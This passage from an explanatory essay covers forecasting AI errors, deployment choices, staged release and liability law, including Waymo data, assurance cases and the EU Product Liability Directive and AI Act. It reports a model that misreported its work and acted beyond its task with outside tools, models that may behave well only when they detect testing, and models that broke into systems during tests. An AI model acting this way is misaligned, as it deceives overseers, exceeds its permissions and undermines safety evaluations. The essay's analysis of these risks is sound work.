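The limit on loss is there because predictors can be overconfident. Suppose ω is 0.95, the limit σ is 0.05, and a predictor gives a self-driving car a 99% chance of success on every foggy trip. If the car completes only 80% of them, the average Brier loss is 0.80 × 0.20 + (0.99 − 0.80)² ≈ 0.20. That is about four times the limit, so the foggy trips don't qualify by themselves, despite the 99% forecast.

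Both conditions use averages, which can hide a dangerous group of cases. For example, if 900 trips on straight roads each have a 99% chance of success, 100 mountain trips each have a 60% chance, and the predictor gives these probabilities correctly, then average success is 95.1% and the average loss is about 0.03. All 1,000 trips therefore qualify, although a passenger in the mountains faces a 40% chance of failure. Developers can prevent this with a reject rule that refuses any individual trip with a predicted chance of success below 95%.

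### When the less accurate system is the better choice

A company wants to automate the processing of 1,000 invoices. System A gets 50 wrong, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones. System B gets 100 wrong, but an assessor flags 150 invoices that contain 90 of the errors. Each uncorrected error costs $100. A person can check an invoice for $5 and, we assume for now, always corrects any error in it.

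| | Invoices checked | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no checks | 0 | 50 | $5,000 |
| A, check everything | 1,000 | 0 | $5,000 |
| B, no checks | 0 | 100 | $10,000 |
| B, check flagged invoices | 150 | 10 | $1,750 |

Although B makes twice as many errors as A, it costs about a third as much because the company can act on the forecasts. If the company had nobody to check the flagged invoices, B would cost twice as much as A.

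The choice between A and B also depends on the price of a check. If a check costs c dollars, B costs 1,000 + 150c dollars, which is less than A's $5,000 as long as c is below about $27. If a check costs less than about $1.20, the cheapest policy is to check every invoice, and then it makes no difference which system the company buys.

The same costs can help set ω. Checking an invoice is worthwhile if the chance of an error times $100 is more than $5, so the company should check any invoice whose predicted chance of success is below 95%. If an error cost $1,000, the threshold would be 99.5%.

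But this assessor is unusually good. It catches 90% of the errors and flags fewer than 7% of the correct invoices. If its scores for right and wrong cases follow two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.98. With an AUROC of 0.84, which demand levels achieved on familiar tasks, the company would do best to check about 480 invoices, and B would cost about $3,500. With 0.75, which they achieved on unseen benchmarks, it would do best to check about 650, and B would cost about $4,300. B would still be cheaper than A, but would lose most of its advantage.

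Real reviewers also miss errors and introduce new ones. If they catch 80% of the errors among the 150 flagged invoices and wrongly change 2% of the correct ones, about 29 errors remain and B costs $3,670. If they catch fewer than about 65% of the errors, B costs more than A. The nurse in the earlier example caught 40% of the model's errors on hard cases, and at that rate B would cost $7,270. An assessor tends to flag hard cases, so the company should measure its reviewers' catch rate on flagged invoices, not on a random sample.

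### Where driverless cars may drive

Developers limit each driverless car to an operational design domain (ODD), a list of the conditions it is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. An ODD is the closest practical equivalent of an operating envelope, but developers choose it rather than measure it, so a car can still often go wrong at a junction inside its ODD.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

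| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |

The figures imply about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few crashes, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. With a generous allowance for luck, the reduction would still be about 85%.

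The comparison includes all crashes, whoever was at fault. Waymo adjusts the human crash rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. Some of the human drivers were drunk or distracted, so the figures don't show that the cars are safer than a careful driver. The data cover surface streets in cities with little snow, and the results apply only to similar conditions. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars use only roads mapped in advance.

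Waymo's cars have not driven far enough for us to judge their death rate separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths over this distance. With so few expected, a fleet twice as safe as human drivers could easily have the same number of deaths as one that was no safer. The record also provides little evidence about dangers that have not yet occurred, such as a faulty update that makes every car in the fleet fail in the same week.

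Waymo's crash record combines results from all its software versions, which makes the averages more precise but gives weaker evidence about the next version. Before releasing a new version, Waymo uses other tests and a safety case to decide whether it is safe enough. It uses the crash record only afterwards, to check that process.

The data are more informative about kinds of failure. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. An insurer could therefore predict what sort of claim to expect, though not any particular crash.

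### Trusting a component or guarding it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the more general "assurance case", which has the same structure. The main claim, for example that a taxi can carry passengers in Phoenix without a driver, is supported by narrower claims, such as that the car can stop in time for a pedestrian. Each of these rests on further claims or on evidence. The argument must also justify its assumptions, such as that the roads will be dry.

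This format suits systems without a formal specification because it can combine different kinds of evidence. A proof might support the claim about the emergency brake, random tests the claim about the error rate, and a hazard analysis the claim that engineers have considered the main dangers. The conclusion is only as strong as this evidence, and a well-organised case can still omit a hazard.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways to build such a case when a system contains a learned component. In the "trustworthiness" approach, developers train, test and examine the component until they are confident that it will behave well. In the "dependability" approach, developers assume that the component will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler systems that limit the damage. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the second approach and regard the two as ends of a spectrum.

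Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. The company would need strong evidence that the agent almost never pays the wrong amount before trusting it to work unguarded. It could instead guard the agent with a small conventional program that blocks any payment over $1,000 or to an account that is not on an approved list. The company could then predict that it would lose at most $1,000 on any single payment, even if it knew little about the agent. But the program would still allow a $900 payment to an approved supplier who was owed $90.

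Bloomfield and Rushby give three strategies for making systems dependable. Engineers can avoid faults, tolerate them by correcting errors before they cause a failure, or limit the harm from failures, as when a faulty train comes to a halt. Conventional aircraft software depends mainly on avoiding faults, because engineers understand its design almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers cannot currently understand machine learning that well, so they rely on the other two strategies.

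However, a guard, like any run-time monitor, needs a definition of what must not happen. A guard that keeps a driverless car away from pedestrians must also detect them, which usually takes machine learning too. Bloomfield and Rushby propose several layers, in which each guard that contains machine learning has a simpler or different guard of its own, until the last layer is a conventional program that engineers can check thoroughly. This works best if the layers don't all fail in the same conditions, such as fog.

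The more harm a system could do, the more assurance it needs. As a rough guide, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest failure rates of about 10⁻³ for weak assurance, 10⁻⁶ for modest and 10⁻⁹ for strong, and say that a risk to humanity's survival might call for 10⁻¹². Testing alone might support a rate of 10⁻³, but by the 3/n rule, supporting 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹² would take far more tests than is feasible.

### Decisions about frontier models

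A self-driving car can be limited to certain roads, but people use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, for almost anything. Developers therefore have to decide whether to release a model largely from tests of how it tends to behave and what harm it could do.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

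Both faults make errors harder to predict or catch. Reviewers who rely on a model's account of its work will miss more errors if that account is false, and a model that goes beyond its task can fail in ways that tests of the task did not cover. In the invoice example, reviewers with an 80% catch rate let through 28 of system B's 100 errors. If a new version makes only 80 errors and the assessor flags the same share of them, but misleading reports reduce the reviewers' catch rate to 60%, about 37 errors get through. The company would then have a good reason to keep using the old version, even though the new one is more capable.

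Developers must also judge risks that no test has yet shown. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised much like a safety case. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report argues there, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other forms of misalignment.

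Anthropic concludes that unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" from four kinds of evidence: earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It argues that each alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is sound only if they would not all mislead for the same reason. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could undermine more than one of them, and Anthropic lists models' awareness of being tested among the report's limitations.

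Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but made no redactions.

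If the methods would give much the same result whether the risk was low or high, the result is weak evidence that the risk is low. The conclusion that the risk is low then depends on the models having limited abilities, which are also hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the trend of earlier models.

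Such a judgement also goes out of date quickly. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the length of task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If a model had to handle tasks four times as long before it became dangerous, this margin would last about seven months. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on much more of Anthropic's private data and agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

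### Predictability or average benefit?

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should put predictability before performance, because users otherwise can't know when to rely on a system, when to overrule it or when to leave it switched off. Since average success also matters, the paper recommends looking for systems that no alternative beats on both predictability and average success. This test rules out neither system in the invoice example, since A is more accurate and B's errors are easier to predict.

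Their measure of unpredictability doesn't settle the choice either. Someone who forecasts a 95% chance of success for each of A's invoices has an average Brier loss of 0.048. Someone who uses the flags to forecast B's results has almost the same loss, 0.046. B is cheaper because its errors are concentrated in a small group of invoices that people can check, and that concentration matters more to the deployment decision than the average loss.

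Others hold that a large enough average benefit can justify a system whose individual errors nobody can foresee. Doctors already accept this for some medicines. If a drug saves 100 of every 10,000 patients and kills two through a reaction that no test can predict, withholding it until such a test exists would cause many more deaths than it prevented. Waymo makes a similar argument for driverless cars, citing a RAND study that modelled different release dates. The study found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

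Waymo's record supports this view. Nobody could have predicted its cars' individual crashes, and by Waymo's figures, waiting to deploy the cars until somebody could would have led to about 55 more serious crashes. But the argument from average benefit still requires a predictable average. Waymo relies on one when it limits where the cars drive and expects the crash rate there to stay low.

That average is hard to establish when the main danger is a rare disaster. Suppose each use of a system brings a $1 benefit, but one use in a million causes a $10 million loss. On average, the system loses $9 per use. A trial of 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of including no disaster, and would then show a clear benefit. Medicines can have rare side effects too, but one patient's reaction doesn't usually cause another's, whereas a fault in a widely used model exists in every copy. Patients can also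 refuse a drug, but pedestrians can't choose which cars are on the road.

The public may be less tolerant of accidents than the averages suggest. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even a tenfold reduction in Germany's roughly 3,200 annual road deaths would not be enough, because 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. In San Francisco, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which dragged the victim several yards. Cruise then lost its licence to operate there, though its poor response to the accident probably contributed. Releasing a system early can therefore delay its benefits if it provokes such a reaction.

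Average benefit is a good enough reason to deploy when each error does limited harm, the errors are mostly independent of each other, and there is enough experience to know the average. The Waymo evidence nearly meets these conditions for injuries. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier models that might cause a catastrophe. Before releasing such a model, developers need to know much more about the ways it could fail and the worst harm it could do.

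### Releasing a system in stages

Developers who remain uncertain can limit the harm from a mistaken forecast by first releasing the system to a small share of traffic. Suppose a service with a million uses a day has an undetected fault that affects one use in 100,000. A full release would cause about 300 failures in the first month. If the new version gets only 1% of the traffic for that month, the developer should expect about three failures and has a 95% chance of at least one. It can then stop the release before the fault reaches everyone else. But a fault that affected one use in ten million would probably not appear in the trial, and would cause a failure about every ten days after full release.

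Bloomfield and Rushby describe a form of staged release called bootstrapping. Engineers may need confidence in a billion hours of operation over a fleet's lifetime, but a small fleet might run for only 100,000 hours in its first year. If they are already 95% confident that the system has no faults, a test of n hours without a failure supports a forecast of about 10n more failure-free hours, rather than about n. A failure-free test of 10,000 hours is enough for the first year, and experience from that year helps justify a larger fleet in the next.

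The safety engineer Philip Koopman has criticised bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that prior confidence is essential and that early users bear more risk than later ones. They consider this acceptable if the risk is tolerable from the start. Prior confidence in aircraft software comes from understanding its design, which they think is infeasible for learned components. The method therefore suits a simple guard better than the model it guards. It also assumes that the future will resemble the past, so a major update can make much earlier experience irrelevant.

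Staged release helps only if someone notices the failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search that the company ran after its first search missed the January break-in. The company scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. If Anthropic had noticed the January incident at once, it could have corrected the faulty test setup before the later incidents.

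Aviation has a well-established system for acting on such discoveries. Airlines report incidents promptly, investigators look for the cause, and the US regulator can order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying and some repairs are imperfect. Repairing a learned system is less certain to help, because retraining can introduce errors in cases that the old version got right. It is often safer to return to the previous version while engineers test the repair.

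Developers should decide before release which results would make them withdraw a system, because withdrawing it is harder once customers depend on it. They also need to be able to withdraw it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded, and withdrawal doesn't undo a payment or a crash that has already happened. When the possible harm is harder to reverse, a developer needs more of the evidence before the first stage begins.

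## Who is accountable for an error that no one foresaw?

Suppose the hospital's triage model rates a man with chest pain 2 out of 5, a nurse approves the rating, and he dies of a heart attack at home. Nobody had expected the model to fail on a record like his. His family may want compensation and may want to know whom to blame. The law sometimes makes a company pay for harm it could not have foreseen, but few people think anyone deserves blame for such harm.

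### Foreseeability in negligence

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. In common-law countries such as the United States, Britain and Canada, a claimant must usually show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused harm that was not too remote. At several of these steps, courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm.

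Two British rulings from the 1960s show what "kind of harm" means. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, welders at a nearby wharf accidentally set it alight, and the wharf burned. The ship's charterer was not liable because it could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The employer was liable because anyone could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child, even if nobody could have foreseen the explosion.

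So it may be enough for the family to show that the hospital could have foreseen that the model would sometimes rate seriously ill patients too low. They do not have to show that the hospital could have predicted this particular wrong rating.

Whether an error was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes the harm. If the description is "a harmful output", nearly every failure of a language model is foreseeable, but if it includes every detail of the case, almost none are. Courts have no formula for choosing the description. The delivery robot that blocked a woman in a wheelchair is an intermediate case. Its makers had obviously thought about collisions, but they could argue that injury from a stationary robot is a different kind of harm.

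The defendant must also have failed to take a reasonable precaution. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. The company with 1,000 invoices used the same arithmetic to decide which ones to check. The rule also works for rare disasters. If one use in a million causes a $10 million loss, P × L is $10 per use, so a safeguard that prevents the loss for $1 per use is worth having, although nobody can say which use will fail. Courts rarely do the sum explicitly, and for new systems P is often the number that nobody knows.

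### How unpredictable errors affect a claim

Unpredictable errors can make negligence harder to prove. Selbst (2020) argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that people who use AI at work often cannot foresee its particular errors, so a court may find that they behaved reasonably. If nothing distinguished a patient's record from those the model rated correctly, the patient's family will struggle to say what a nurse who relied on the rating should have done differently.

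They may also struggle to prove that a precaution would have saved him. Suppose the hospital had skipped the nurse's check, and she would have caught 40% of the model's errors on hard cases like this one. Civil courts usually require proof that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If the 40% figure were the only evidence, the check would probably have made no difference, and the claim would fail. Some US states soften this rule in medical cases by awarding part of the damages for a lost chance.

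Being unable to predict individual errors can strengthen a claim against the organisation that chose the system. A hospital that knows its model misrates 5% of patients, but not which ones, can expect about 500 wrong ratings in 10,000. The family of a misrated patient could then ask why the hospital used the model for chest pain, or why it had no better safeguard. The hospital can't easily defend itself by saying it never tested the model, because the court asks what a reasonable hospital would have known.

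Consider two imaginary cars, A and F. The owner of A may be negligent in taking it over a winding mountain pass. F's failures have no visible pattern, so we cannot fault its owner for choosing one trip over another, but we can fault them for using the car at all.

### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless. In product liability, the main example, the claimant generally has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

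In the United States, strict product liability differs less from negligence than this suggests. A product that departs from its intended design has a manufacturing defect, and its maker is liable however careful it was. But when the design is at fault, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the "foreseeable risks of harm", in the words of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Learned software mostly raises claims about design. All copies of a model are the same, as Floridi and colleagues pointed out about programs in general, so a copy that errs has seldom departed from its design. Liability for its errors can therefore still depend on whether the risk was foreseeable, even under a rule that is supposed to be strict.

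### What courts have decided so far

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim, a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its website chatbot had misinformed a passenger. When his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, but the tribunal replied that this would treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

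The tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. It did not ask whether the airline could have predicted the chatbot's answer. The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline offered little evidence about how the chatbot worked. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence.

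*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash in Florida on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo was badly injured. The claimants argued that Autopilot's design was defective, partly because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not intended for and did too little to keep them attentive.

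In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash that happened after a driver dropped his phone, and ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Driver inattention while using automation is a well-documented kind of failure, so the jury did not need to believe that Tesla could have predicted a dropped phone at that junction.

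The trial judge let the verdict stand, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*. If the court calculated that limit from Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall from about $243 million to about $172 million. The attorneys general argue that excessive punitive damages hold back innovations that benefit society. The appeal was still pending that month.

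The suits against OpenAI are at a much earlier stage. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on common policies. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

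A claim that a company misdescribed its product depends less on whether the company could foresee a particular conversation than on what it knew about the general risk. A developer that has estimated how many replies in 100,000 will contain some kind of misbehaviour can therefore show that it took the problem seriously, but it can hardly say afterwards that nobody foresaw the problem.

### The European Union's new rules on defective products

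The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The EU corrected this date in May 2026 from the 9 December of the original text.) The old rules still cover earlier products, so two versions of the same model may fall under different laws.

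The new directive treats software as a product and exempts only free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies as part of a business. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Nobody is entitled to expect a triage model to be right every time, so a single wrong rating may not prove a defect. The family would have a stronger case if the model missed heart attacks much more often than nurses do.

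The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. For a learned system this could mean tracing an error through billions of parameters, so the directive eases this burden. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

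In technically or scientifically complex cases, the court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them and shows that they are likely. The family would still need some evidence, such as a metamorphic test showing that the model's rating rises from 2 to 5 when someone lists the man's symptoms in a different order. The test would not explain the error, but it could help persuade a court that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

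### Defects that no one could have discovered

Under the development risk defence, a company escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The word "objective" means that a company cannot rely on its own ignorance if others knew how to find the defect.

An English case about the similar defence in the 1985 rules suggests how courts might treat random errors. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfused blood. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but for part of the period they had no test to identify which bags. The judge still rejected the defence because the risk was known. A developer who knows a model's error rate but cannot say which cases will fail is in much the same position. The ruling does not bind courts in the EU, but if they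 follow its reasoning, the defence will cover only kinds of failure that were previously unknown.

In principle, testers could find a fault that one prompt in a hundred million triggers, but no developer runs enough prompts to do so. A court would face the hard question of whether such a fault was discoverable. Better methods of forecasting rare failures would make it harder to use the defence that a fault was undiscoverable, because developers could have discovered more faults.

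The defence also takes into account what people learn after release, for as long as the product stays within the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers therefore has to keep up with new research about it. It also cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after release if the cause was an update within its control, or the lack of one that was needed for safety and that it could have supplied.

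Another rule protects people like the nurse. If a defect and someone else's mistake both contribute to the harm, the manufacturer still owes the injured person full compensation, so it could not reduce the family's award by arguing that the nurse should have caught the error.

### What the directive leaves out

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. Property used only for professional purposes is excluded. The directive would therefore not cover Moffatt's air fare or a company's loss from a mistranslated contract. It also would not help the organisations whose systems AI models broke into during the cybersecurity tests of 2026.

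The directive is also aimed mainly at companies that make or supply products. A claim against the hospital for using the model badly would usually fall under national fault rules. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have renewed the debate, including over harm during testing and before commercial release. European lawmakers disagree about reviving the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

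### Which countries have passed the new rules?

An EU directive takes full effect only when each member state writes it into national law, and the deadline for the Product Liability Directive is 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain.

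Germany has since passed its law. The press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced the parliamentary vote in October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) confirms that the new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. The Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). People generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until their country has implemented it, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. An Austrian claimant may therefore have a harder case than a German one for a while.

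The national laws also differ on unforeseen errors. Finland has long excluded the development risk defence and will continue to, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. The directive allows both choices. Finland and Sweden have also proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption in complex cases. Reed Smith notes that the directive does not expressly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

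### What the AI Act requires before anything goes wrong

Liability rules determine who pays after an accident, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties that apply beforehand. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which include those for emergency patient triage.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, including by overriding or stopping it, and mentions automation bias. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions.

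None of these duties requires a provider to predict every failure. The Act deals with unpredicted failures mainly through monitoring. Providers must collect data on how the system performs in use and add newly discovered risks to their analysis, so a failure that was unforeseeable at release becomes foreseeable once it has occurred.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A system released before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

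Unfinished technical standards are one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Until the others appear, a provider has little official guidance on what level of accuracy is "appropriate".

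If a firm turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the Omnibus also generally requires the original provider to tell that firm about the system's "known limitations and failure modes". This duty takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, and it does not apply if the original provider has clearly ruled out such a change.

One new rule in the Act depends on predictability. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as any system whose provider lacks adequate safeguards and whose design makes such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". "Reproducible" suggests that a single output that nobody can obtain again would not be enough. This resembles the distinction between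 consistent and inconsistent errors, but the Act gives no figure for how often the output must recur.

### Is anyone to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. The programmer of a conventional machine meets this condition because the machine follows the programmer's instructions. When a machine learns from experience, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold them responsible. The machine cannot bear responsibility either. Society could stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

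Many critics reply that people can deserve blame for choosing to use an unpredictable system. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink and drive. Similarly, a developer who releases a system knowing that it will fail in unforeseen ways has chosen to take that risk.

Holding whoever decided to deploy the system accountable makes sense when that decision was reckless, but less so when it was reasonable. If a driverless taxi has far fewer crashes than human drivers and its developer has taken sensible precautions, an unforeseen crash may be nobody's fault. Königs (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, questions whether such responsibility gaps are a serious problem. When nobody has done wrong, as with a medicine's rare side effect, strict liability or a public fund can still compensate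 the victim's family.

Matthias's argument also treats prediction as all or nothing. People can often predict how many errors a learned system will make, and sometimes which kinds, even when they cannot predict the individual cases. Likewise, they can be responsible for a kind of error without having foreseen each case. If tests showed that a triage model ignored the word "no" and the developer released it anyway, the developer is to blame for errors of that kind, including those in records that nobody had seen. Matthias's argument is stronger for kinds of error that no reasonable test would have revealed.

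A harmful error often has too many possible culprits. De Haas and Houkes made this point about conventional software. For a triage model, the possible culprits also include the people who supplied its data, adapted it, bought it and checked its ratings. Each may have made a small and fairly reasonable decision. An investigator may find no one person who deserves the blame for a death, even if better decisions by several of them would have prevented it.

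### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system makes an error that no one foresaw, its human operator often takes the blame, even though the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

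One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. Much of the coverage blamed the pilots. Elish points out that they had to take over suddenly in a confusing situation, after automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand. The Tempe crash fits the same pattern, since prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber.

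Some experimental evidence supports her argument. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the human more than the machine.

Courts do not always follow this pattern. The jury in *Benavides* put two-thirds of the responsibility on the driver, which is consistent with Elish's argument, but it also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone. The EU directive goes further and does not let a third party's mistake reduce what the manufacturer owes.

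Rules that require human oversight could make the problem worse. If the law requires a nurse to review every rating, the hospital has a named person to blame when one is wrong, whether or not she had the time or information to notice the error. The AI Act tries to guard against this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the hospital has also measured how often she catches errors, and knows that she catches 40% of them on hard cases, it cannot fairly treat each one she misses as a personal failing.

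### Reporting, insurance and audits

Incident reports can help other organisations foresee an error that the first one did not. Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 if someone has died. In practice it cannot take effect until the postponed rules define which systems are high-risk. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. A failure can be reported only if someone notices it, and Anthropic took months to discover some of its models' break-ins.

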